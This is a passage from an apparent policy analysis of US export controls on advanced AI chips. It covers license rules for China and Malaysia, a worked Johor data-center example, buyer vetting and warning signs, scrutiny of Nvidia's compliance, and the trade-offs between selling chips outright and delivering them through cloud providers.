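The rule carried out a decision President Trump announced on December 8, 2025. He would let approved Chinese customers buy H200s in return for a 25% payment to the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). A 25% duty on such chips took effect the same day as the BIS rule. The duty applies to chips made abroad that pass through the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced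 Computing Commodities*. Chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States before they go to China because the BIS rule requires an American laboratory to test them first.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, and for each shipment it may test a sample it chooses itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter must then find another before its applications qualify for case-by-case review again.

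Several of the other conditions protect American customers. The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay US orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve the US market. Total exports of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. The regulation measures this by the chips' aggregate TPP rather than the number of units, but for a single model with a fixed TPP the result is the same. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, the limit for China and Macau would be 300,000. A chip designed only for the Chinese market could not qualify because, with no US shipments, its limit would be zero.

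The remaining certifications concern the Chinese customer. The applicant has to:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no military or listed user will get remote access
- describe the customer's physical security and its know-your-customer checks
- list any intended remote users who are in, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela
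- verify, if the customer rents out the chips, that it will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.

These promises are much harder to check than the chips. A laboratory can measure a chip's memory bandwidth, but the list of remote users comes from the customer or another party to the sale. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of the certifications, which should be easier for American sales figures than for the customer list of a data center in Shanghai. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year. A complete application does not guarantee a license, because BIS and the other reviewing agencies decide each case.

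The milder policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports, in-country transfers, and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Beijing company can therefore have its application for H200s considered on the merits if it wants them in Beijing, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for its subsidiary in Johor. BIS probably drew this distinction because chips shipped from the United States pass through the laboratory and customs and are easier to count toward the cap.

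### The Johor order with two different owners

Suppose the seller in the Johor case applies the tests in December 2026. In one version of the case, a wholly Malaysian company owns the operator, and in the other, the operator is a subsidiary of an American company.

| Test | Malaysian-owned operator | US-owned operator |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100, class 3A090.a | H100, class 3A090.a |
| Destination | License required for Malaysia | No license required, but the seller must report |
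| Headquarters | No further requirement | No further requirement |
| End use | License required if the seller knows of a barred use | License required if the seller knows of a barred use |
| Listed parties | License required if a party is on the Entity List | License required if a party is on the Entity List |
| Result | The seller must apply for a license | The seller may ship without one if the end use and the parties raise no problem |

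The chips, the building and the intended customers could be the same in both versions. If the operator is Malaysian-owned, the destination alone means the seller has to apply for a license, but the seller still cannot skip the other tests. The application has to be truthful about the end user and the end use, and BIS will want to know who will rent the machines. A license for a Malaysian cloud business would be little help if the real user turned out to be someone else.

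The American parent removes only the destination requirement. If the seller knows that a Chinese developer will rent most of the 4,096 chips, the data center control still applies to the US-owned operator. If the parent were in Beijing, the order would need a license because of both the destination and the parent's headquarters, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

The date of each shipment also matters, because an operator seldom receives 512 servers at once. A batch that reached the Malaysian-owned operator in October 2026 would have needed no license on account of its destination, but a batch that left the factory in December would. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional grace period of 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster. Some details could still change, because BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19,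 2027.

### After delivery

All these tests are based on the facts on the day of the sale, but a server can run for years, and its owner may later sell it, find new customers or be bought by another company.

The law requires an owner who resells chips to repeat the tests. If the US-owned operator sold a hundred of its servers to a Malaysian company with no American parent, the exclusion would not apply and the operator would need a license. If it sold them to a Japanese company in Japan, it would not need a license based on the destination, but it would still have to check the buyer's headquarters, the end use and the lists. The original seller may never hear of either sale, in which case compliance depends on whether a company in Johor knows American export law and chooses to follow it. The Malaysian government has at least supported the rules in public, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres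 must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports.

A change of customers can also create a new license requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that the data center control applies when an operator switches from a permitted use to a barred one after the export, even if it had no part in the original sale. The original exporter is responsible for what it knew at the time of the transaction. If the exporter made honest inquiries and the operator took on a Chinese developer a year later, the operator needs the license, not the exporter.

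The rules are less clear when the operator itself is sold. Suppose the American parent sells its Malaysian subsidiary to a Chinese group. The servers stay where they are, and the same Malaysian company still owns the chips. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a sale of shares counts. The headquarters test would clearly apply to the subsidiary's next order, but by then the Chinese group would already control 4,096 chips.

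BIS can guard against this when it grants a license, for example by requiring the operator to give notice before a change of ownership. The US-owned operator's purchase involves no license, so the seller would have to put such a condition in the sales contract and would need some way to find out if the operator broke it.

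## Checking who is behind an order

The license tests depend on facts about the buyer, which a dishonest buyer will misstate. Checking those facts is called vetting, due diligence, or know-your-customer checks, and US law leaves the method largely to the seller. When BIS reaffirmed the headquarters test in May 2026, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not require due diligence to keep chip producers' orders from reaching Chinese subsidiaries in third countries. Careless vetting is still risky because the destination and headquarters tests apply whether or not the seller knows the facts. A seller who fails to notice that a buyer's parent company is based in Beijing has still made an unlicensed export, and the seller's good faith mainly affects how severely BIS responds.

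### What a seller checks

The seller first confirms the buyer's identity by looking up its legal name, date of incorporation and address in the official company register, because a buyer can forge its own copies of the registration documents. The seller then sends someone to the address, or at least calls a number that did not come from the buyer.

To trace the chain of ownership, the seller identifies each shareholder, then that shareholder's owners, and continues until it reaches individuals or a company with widely held shares. At each level it records the percentage held and the location of the headquarters. The seller often can't trace ownership past a holding company in a place where the company register is closed to the public, or past a nominee, a person who holds shares on someone else's behalf. It then has to ask the buyer for a signed ownership chart and supporting documents.

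The seller also looks into the buyer's directors and funding, because share registers do not show who runs a company or pays its bills. The 4,096 chips in the Johor order would cost roughly $100 million to $200 million at the $25,000 to $50,000 per H100 in Epoch's smuggling cases. A young company seldom has that much money of its own, so the seller needs to know whether a lender, an investor or a customer is providing it.

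An order should be plausible given the buyer's business history. A realtor, such as the alleged front company in the Tampa case, has no obvious need for AI servers. Trade records can also help. C4ADS traced Nvidia chips to Chinese users by combining Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data, and a large chip company can afford the same kind of research.

The data center has to exist and have enough electricity. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, including its other processors, memory and fans. The 512 servers for Johor would need a little over 5 megawatts, and perhaps 7 with cooling. With the buyer's consent, the seller can ask the local utility whether the site has a connection that large.

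The order should also match the buyer's stated need. Training a large model requires fast network links between servers, so a buyer who wants 512 servers for training should be able to say where the switches and cables will come from. A buyer who plans to rent out the machines should have some idea of who will rent them, though vetting those customers is the cloud provider's job.

If an order comes through resellers, the seller has to vet each one and then speak to the end user directly, because otherwise it knows only what the resellers choose to pass on.

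Finally, the seller gets the answers in writing, in an end-use statement. The buyer names the end user, the site and the purpose, confirms where its parent company is headquartered, and promises not to resell or move the chips without any legally required license. Smugglers will sign this too, but the statement makes it hard for them to claim later that they misunderstood the terms. The contract can also include a right to inspect the machines.

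### BIS's warning signs

BIS has long published a list of "red flags", or warning signs, for exporters of all kinds of goods. In May 2025 it added guidance on the diversion of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that some of the new signs concern data centers and companies that rent out computing power. In the table, the first three signs come from the chip guidance and the others from the general list. Most of them can have innocent explanations.

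| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has no record of buying advanced chips before the October 2022 controls | Many AI cloud companies are young | The founders' work history, audited accounts |
| The seller cannot tell where the buyer or its parent has its headquarters | The owners use a holding company for tax reasons | Register extracts for every level of ownership |
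| The data center cannot show that it has the power, cooling and space | The building is unfinished | A utility contract, a site visit, delivery in stages |
| The product does not suit the buyer's business | The buyer is entering a new market | A business plan, newly hired engineers |
| The buyer declines routine installation or maintenance | It has its own technicians | Their names and experience |
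| A freight forwarder is the final destination | The forwarder is combining shipments | Confirmation of delivery from the data center |

Under BIS's general guidance, a seller can usually take the buyer's word unless they see a warning sign, which creates a duty to ask. If the seller ships without asking, BIS can treat that as conscious disregard of a known fact and infer "knowledge" from it.

A company cannot protect itself by avoiding information that might reveal a problem with an order. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators quoted BIS's warning against such "self-blinding" and argued that Nvidia could not waive or outsource its due diligence. An exporter would be self-blinding if, for example, it told its sales staff never to ask who would rent the chips.

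When a warning sign appears, the seller should hold the shipment and ask the buyer for an explanation. It should check the answer with someone other than the buyer, such as the utility or the bank. It should then reconsider the whole order, since an answer that explains one fact may contradict another. If this resolves the doubt, the seller can record its reasons and proceed, provided it has any license it needs. If the doubt remains, BIS advises the seller to drop the sale or submit all the facts to the agency and wait. Whoever decides should not earn a commission on the order.

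### Ownership, headquarters and control

Some buyers have owners on the Entity List. The suspended Affiliates Rule counted the combined direct and indirect stakes of such owners toward its 50% threshold, so two listed companies owning 30% and 20% of a buyer would reach it.

A company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies counts as restricted itself, and its own holdings then count in full. If a listed company owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of the buyer, the rule covers the buyer, even though multiplying the stakes gives the listed company an economic share of only 25%. If the listed company owned 49% of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the buyer, the economic share would be 49% and the rule would not apply.

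The rule also made smaller ownership stakes a warning sign. A seller that knew a listed party owned part of a buyer had to find out how much. If the seller could not find out, it had to resolve the doubt another way or apply for a license.

None of this is in force in December 2026. BIS extended the rule's suspension into January 2027 and left the public comments on it for a later rulemaking. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the US and China. On November 9, China also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the rule returns therefore probably depends on trade talks as much as on the risk of diversion, and exporters have to prepare for either outcome.

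The headquarters test, by contrast, catches the foreign subsidiary of a Beijing company even if the parent is on no list.

Neither test works well when a company is controlled by someone who doesn't own it. A Malaysian company with Malaysian shareholders passes both, even if a Chinese developer lends it the money for the chips, chooses its directors and rents every chip. The seller would have to discover the arrangement from loan contracts and customer lists, and the end-use control would then require a license. BIS can also add such a company to the Entity List by name, but only after discovering the arrangement.

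Buyers with American addresses can also have Chinese owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two California-based Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. A sale within the United States is not an export, so Chinese ownership does not by itself mean that the seller needs a license, but it is a good reason for the seller to ask where the chips will run and who will use them.

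### Vetting the Johor operator

Suppose the seller now vets the Malaysian-owned operator in Johor. The company register shows that it was incorporated in 2024, so it cannot have bought any chips before October 2022. This is a warning sign, so the seller asks about it. The founders say they ran data centers for a Malaysian telephone company for ten years, and their former employer confirms this. The utility confirms an 8-megawatt connection in the operator's name, and the seller's engineer finds a finished hall with working cooling. The seller can treat the warning sign as resolved, because the operator is new only because its founders left their jobs to start it, and the site can run the machines.

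The funding is more troubling. The operator has $5 million of its own, and a Singapore company is lending it nearly all the rest. The loan contract reserves 3,600 of the 4,096 chips for a customer whom the lender will name later, and it lets the lender appoint most of the directors. When the seller asks who owns the lender, the operator says this is confidential.

The seller should stop the sale at this point because an unknown party would control the board and about 88% of the chips, so the seller cannot identify the end user. Shipping anyway would look very much like conscious disregard, even though the seller has no proof that the lender is Chinese and some lawful investors want privacy. The signed end-use statement does not help, because the operator may not know who the customer will be.

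The order needs a license in any case, and the seller would have to disclose the loan terms to BIS in its application and admit that it does not know who is behind the lender. If the lender later turns out to be, say, a Canadian pension fund, and the customer a Malaysian bank, the seller can reopen the order.

### Criticism of Nvidia's checks

By October 2026, US officials had identified gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling, according to Dent (2026) in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The Treasury Secretary later questioned whether the company had knowingly sold chips to shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for an answer by June 18, 2026 on whether the board's audit committee considered the diversion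 of billions of dollars' worth of products a material legal risk.

In November, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider, in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month.

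The timing suggests that the government's request, rather than Nvidia's own vetting, prompted the decision, though Nvidia may have had other reasons. If Commerce had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 without warning Nvidia, it left Nvidia to judge the customer without knowing of those suspicions. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that Nvidia itself was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

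### Licenses for companies with empty offices

A government review can also fail. In November 2026, The New York Times investigated New Matrix, a 17-month-old Chinese company that the Commerce Department had approved to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into servers. The report, reprinted in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), describes the company's listed Beijing address as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. New Matrix was not in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it.

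Chinese corporate records link New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, identifies the fund as Wise Road. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. The newspaper had earlier visited another approved company, Maginfra, and found an office that appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

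An empty office does not prove diversion, since a young company may have moved or may work at another site. But visiting the listed address is one of the cheapest checks available, and BIS should have asked for an explanation before it approved the company. The Affiliates Rule might not have helped, because the reported links do not show that Wise Road owns half of New Matrix. New Matrix is in China and needed a license anyway, so the weak point was the review of its application.

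Haste may be part of the explanation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the license terms.

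BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. Nvidia said that China had strictly limited H200 imports and that it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. The import limits may mean that few chips have reached the approved companies so far, but they don't show that the companies are genuine. The Chinese procurement records described earlier suggest that some military buyers do want Nvidia chips.

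### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia has tightened its checks. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its list of approved customers by more than half, sent inspectors to sites and called customers to see whether their businesses were genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Nvidia also requires companies seeking its cloud partner status, particularly in Southeast Asia, to enroll in a system that monitors their chips, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026).

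On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's board announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the company had also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that a global team evaluates potential sales and looks for warning signs, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

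At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was his first such acknowledgment (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). Warren accused him of having lied repeatedly to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

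On the main legal question, Huang testified that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them to China or would do so. But "knowledge" under the EAR does not require belief, so even if his statement is true, it does not settle whether Nvidia broke the rules. Investigators would need to know which warning signs Nvidia's staff saw in each order and what they did about them.

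Megaspeed also raises a conflict-of-interest problem. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he had not believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had never given her confidential information. Even if all of that is true, employees who vet customers may hesitate to reject one with a personal connection to the chief executive.

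The new board committee could help if compliance staff can take their doubts to it without going through Huang. He testified that the chief security officer would report directly to him, but did not say who the compliance officer would report to. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire said that questions about the diversion of Nvidia's chips remained unanswered. McGuire, a former Biden administration official, had signed the letter asking the Justice Department to investigate the company.

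## Choosing who owns and runs the chips abroad

Even careful vetting leaves some doubt about a foreign company. That doubt matters more if the company takes delivery of 512 servers, which it can truck elsewhere, than if it rents them from an American cloud provider, which can cancel its access.

American suppliers can serve a foreign market in four main ways. In an outright sale, a local operator buys the chips and runs them as it likes within the law. In a conditional sale, the operator must also meet security standards, report on its machines and customers, and admit inspectors. Under managed operation, a local company owns the chips but hires a US cloud provider to run them. In full cloud delivery, the US provider owns and runs the chips, and local customers rent computing time.

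### Who controls what

| | Outright sale | Conditional sale | Managed operation | Full cloud delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the hardware | Local operator | Local operator | Local owner | US provider, often in a rented building |
| Controls administrator access | Local operator | Local operator, under agreed rules | US provider | US provider |
| Sees usage | Local operator | Local operator; US officials through reports | US provider; the owner as far as the contract allows | US provider |
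| Can cut service off | Local operator | Local operator; BIS can only stop further shipments | US provider, but the owner keeps the machines | US provider |
| Courts that can easily reach the operator | Local | Local | US, and local if the provider has staff or assets there | US and local |

Administrator access matters most in daily operation. Whoever holds it can create accounts, install software, read the logs and wipe a machine. A local operator with these powers could rent half its chips to a barred user and leave the rental out of its reports. Under managed operation, the owner would need the US provider's help to do that.

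When a provider cuts off service, it closes accounts and withdraws its software, but the chips in the local owner's building still work, and the owner might be able to run them with other software. Managed operation therefore protects well against an owner who wants to serve a barred user secretly, but less well against one willing to break openly with the provider.

After a suspected violation, a US court can order an American provider to hand over its logs, and prosecutors can charge its executives. If a Malaysian operator has no staff or assets in the United States, BIS can still put it on the Entity List to cut off its future purchases, but that does not recover chips already sold. Full cloud delivery is also vulnerable, because the host country's police can enter any building on their territory, whoever owns the servers.

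### Why cloud delivery makes smuggling harder

Any intermediary in an ordinary sale can divert a server, as a dealer allegedly did in the Keelung case. A large cloud provider usually orders directly from the manufacturer and has the machines delivered to its own data centers, so fewer people have the chance to divert them.

The provider also keeps a continuous inventory, mainly for commercial reasons. Its software has to track which servers are running in order to assign work to them. If a server stops responding, the provider soon notices and sends a technician, because an idle server earns no money. An outside inspector, by contrast, might not visit for a year.

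Mistakes about a customer are also easier to correct when a cloud provider keeps the chips. If the provider learns that a tenant is a front for a barred user, it can close the account the same day, and the tenant keeps only the results of work already done. A seller who learns this about a buyer no longer controls the chips, which may run for another five years.

None of the smuggling cases described earlier involves servers missing from a large US cloud provider's data centers. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because these companies do not publish their inventories and reporters have mostly looked elsewhere. The argument also depends more on the provider's size and practices than on its nationality.

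Chips can also be diverted after a provider retires them. When a provider replaces its H100s, a contractor may collect them for resale or scrap. The contractor then has custody of the chips, and no software monitors them. The provider's records protect against diversion only if they track each chip until it reaches a lawful buyer or is destroyed.

### The customer behind the account

Full cloud delivery does not stop a Chinese developer from renting the chips. Renting may be easier than smuggling, since the developer doesn't need a warehouse, a freight forwarder or $100 million for hardware.

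The provider knows which account is using which machines, but the account is in the name of whoever opened it, who may not be the one using them. In the Malaysian rental that The Wall Street Journal reported, an American provider would have seen the same local company's name. It would probably have had better records to search afterward, and it could have ended the rental sooner, but only if something had prompted it to look.

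Until November 2026, the provider also had less legal reason to check how customers used the chips, because BIS had treated rented computing power as outside the EAR since 2009, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The Data Center Validated End User program

In October 2024 the US government created a formal version of the conditional sale. A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign buyer the government has approved in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a separate license for each order. BIS already had such a program for buyers in China and India. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) extended it to data centers in countries where advanced chips needed a license, except countries in Country Group D:5. The extended program was useful in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi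 Arabia, but not yet in Malaysia, where most buyers needed no license.

The long application required the operator to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it, and to disclose its dealings with companies on US restricted-party lists. The operator also had to explain who could enter each building, who could log in to the machines, and how it would investigate an incident. It had to state how much computing power each intended use required, so officials could compare that figure with the size of the order. Another part covered the operator's suppliers, to keep prohibited vendors out of the data center.

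The operator's government also had to take part. Officials considered whether the host country had assured the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely, and BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. A government could therefore hold up a well-run operator. BIS said when it announced the program that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would all have to find that an applicant met the standards.

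An approved operator received a letter listing what it could import and on what conditions. The Federal Register notice gives examples, such as barring people who work for Entity List companies and not supplying computing power above set limits to countries of concern. The operator had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Twice a year it had to report:

- its inventory of the items it had received under the program
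- when each item had arrived and who had received it
- how it was using its computing power
- who its customers were and what they did.

The operator also could not transfer the chips to another company in the same country. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* allowed transfers within a country only between approved sites of the same operator.

These duties go well beyond an end-use statement, but they rely heavily on the operator's honesty. If a server were removed the day after a report, almost six months could pass before the next report was due, and a dishonest operator could keep listing it. On-site reviews are a stronger check because an official can compare the list with the servers in the racks, but they work only if BIS has enough staff to carry them out.

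In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the program into universal and national VEUs, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. With universal status, a company from the United States or a close partner country could build in many countries if it kept most of its computing power at home or in partner countries. National status covered a single country, up to a cap. According to the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, national status was meant for operators that owned their computing capacity.

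It is unclear what remains of the program after the November 2026 rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that BIS removed the data center framework from the VEU section of the regulations. If that is right, Malaysian operators lost the VEU route on the same day they first had a use for it. But the newsletter also describes the change as the end of the program's "cap structure", which would be a narrower repeal. BIS says the change rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, and the original program was older than that rule. An operator should therefore check the amended section 748.15 before relying on VEU status, and plan on needing an ordinary license.

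### Approvals in the Gulf

Exports of these chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have required licenses since 2023, and the approvals show how several of the arrangements work side by side.

Microsoft's approvals for the Emirates are an example of full cloud delivery. In November 2025 the company said that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there. The Trump administration approved another 60,400 A100-equivalents in September 2025, in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, a little under a third of an H100's. If Microsoft counted by TPP, the second approval equaled about 19,000 H100s, or between four and five times the Johor order.

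Microsoft said the licenses came with strict cybersecurity and national security conditions. It also said it was using the chips to offer its own models and those from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers, without describing the customers.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. These chips are more than twice as fast as H100s, so each approval covered computing power equal to over 70,000 H100s, or more than 17 times the Johor order. G42 had earlier faced scrutiny in Washington over its ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, and had said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Its approval shows that officials will allow sales to a company whose Chinese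 ties have raised concern if they believe its commitments.

Stargate UAE, a data center project in Abu Dhabi, is closer to managed operation. Under the plan its partners announced in May 2025, G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. That month Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The approvals announced later that year were far smaller, but the proposed split suggests that Washington strongly preferred American operators.

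Little information about compliance is public. The Commerce Department described the requirements only in general terms, and it did so before the chips were delivered, so its announcement could not show whether G42 and Humain had complied. US law generally keeps license applications and the information filed with them confidential. To judge compliance, an outsider would need to know how many chips have arrived, who rents them and what inspectors have found. Neither Microsoft's statement nor the department's announcement includes all three.

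### Should the United States favor its own cloud providers?

The November 2026 rule already favors US-headquartered companies through an exclusion for them in the five diversion-risk countries. Gayed approves of the rule and describes it as an advantage for American companies in some of the world's fastest-growing cloud markets. Gayed also says that the required reports are monthly.

The security case for having US providers run the chips rests partly on custody and partly on jurisdiction. A local operator could match much of the custody by buying directly from the manufacturer, keeping a live inventory and letting an outside auditor see it, but it could not easily subject itself to US courts. A large US provider also has more to lose, because a serious export violation in Johor could endanger its business everywhere, while the owners of a new local company might simply close it. BIS has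 a small enforcement staff and can monitor a few big providers more easily than hundreds of small ones.

An American cloud provider that can cut off a smuggler can also cut off any other customer in the host country. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The dispute was about email and office software, but a hospital or ministry that ran its AI systems on an American cloud could face the same problem. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can also make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

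Contracts can reduce this dependence, for example by guaranteeing notice and a right of appeal before the provider ends a service. But a barred user would get the same notice and could use the time to finish training a model. A sensible compromise would let the provider suspend the suspicious account at once and give the customer a quick hearing afterward, without interrupting service to other customers in the same building.

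Another objection is market concentration. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. A rule that lets them skip the wait for a license helps them against local rivals, even if that isn't its purpose, though its actual effect on competition would have to be measured. Concentration also means that a failure in one company's customer checks could affect data centers in dozens of countries.

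Local operators with no record of diversion have the strongest complaint, because they can't build a record of handling advanced chips responsibly until they are allowed to buy some. The VEU guidelines of January 2025 partly addressed this by accepting a "credible plan" in place of a track record, according to *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations. BIS could do the same with ordinary licenses by approving a small first delivery and allowing more after an inspection. For the 512 Johor servers, that might mean 64 at first and the rest in stages.

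Much of the appeal of nationality as a test is that it is easy for officials to check. But the US-headquarters exclusion is open to American companies of any size, including those with no history in the cloud business. A better rule would require every operator to provide a live inventory and give inspectors access. It would still favor US companies, but only to the extent that their nationality gives US authorities legal reach over them.

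### Four arrangements for the Johor site

The Malaysian-owned operator in Johor has one unresolved problem. Its Singapore lender would appoint most of the operator's directors and reserve 3,600 chips for an unnamed customer.

An outright sale would give the lender nearly full control of the chips. Its directors could decide who holds the administrator accounts, and the seller would have no right to see who was using the chips. BIS would have good reason to refuse a license on these terms.

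BIS could deal with some of this by attaching conditions to the sale. It could require the operator to name the lender's owners, get approval for any customer that takes more than a set share of the chips, and give notice before its ownership changes, and inspectors could count the 512 servers. But the lender's directors would still run the company that writes the reports, so the conditions would work only if BIS had first established who the lender was.

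Under managed operation, a US provider would hold the administrator accounts, and the operator that took out the loan would have to ask the provider for access. The loan would remain a problem because, if the servers secured it and the operator stopped paying, the lender could try to repossess them regardless of what the provider's software showed. The provider could ask for a contract that forbids moving the servers before obtaining any license the law requires, and for the right to buy them if the operator defaults.

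The seller would probably still need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion covers sales to "qualifying U.S.-headquartered ultimate consignees or end users", and here a Malaysian company would take delivery of the chips. The US provider might argue that it is the end user, but a cautious seller would ask BIS before relying on that argument.

With full cloud delivery, the US provider would buy the chips itself and rent the hall. The lender would have no claim on the servers, and the seller would need no destination-based license. The Malaysian company would stop being a cloud company and would rent out space, which would bring in much less revenue. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and is busy 70% of the time, the 4,096 chips would bring in about $50 million a year. Renting out 5.2 megawatts of space at $150 per kilowatt a month would bring in about $9 million a year. The company's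 profit might fall by much less than its revenue, though, because it would avoid borrowing $100 million or more for hardware that loses value quickly.

The unnamed customer could still register a company in Kuala Lumpur and ask the US provider for 3,600 chips. The provider would know where every server was, but it would still have to find out who wanted to use the chips.

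## Renting out computing power without serving barred customers

Before November 2026, a cloud provider could rent 3,600 H100s in Johor to a Beijing developer without a BIS license, even though selling that developer a single H100 required one. The November 2026 rule requires a license for large rentals of this kind, so providers need to know who their tenants are.

### Why renting was not an export

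Export law applies to goods, software and technology when they cross a border or change hands. A rented chip does neither, because it stays in its rack while the customer sends in data and collects the results. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also took the view that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

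BIS's position on rented computing power did little harm in 2009, because most customers who rented could also have bought the machines. The October 2022 controls changed that for Chinese companies. BIS asked for public comments on the problem in October 2023, then left its position unchanged for three more years.

US rules already restricted a few rentals. Providers had to obey US sanctions, and in May 2025 BIS warned that a license might be necessary if a supplier or provider knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Customers rarely disclose such plans, so the warning probably affected few rentals.

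### What section 744.24 controls

Section 744.24, added by the November 2026 rule, attaches the license requirement to the chips and does not declare that renting is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews these applications case by case. A Beijing company that wants to use chips in Johor therefore has better prospects renting them than buying them, because a purchase by its subsidiary faces a presumption of denial.

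The requirement stays with the chips, so it also applies to an operator that takes on large Chinese tenants years after delivery, even one that bought its H100s second-hand.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers the chips in ECCN 3A090 (other than high-bandwidth memory), the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Elsewhere in the EAR, a foreign-made product can escape US control if American parts make up only a small share of its value. This control has no such exception, so an operator cannot claim it for an H100 inside a Malaysian-made server.

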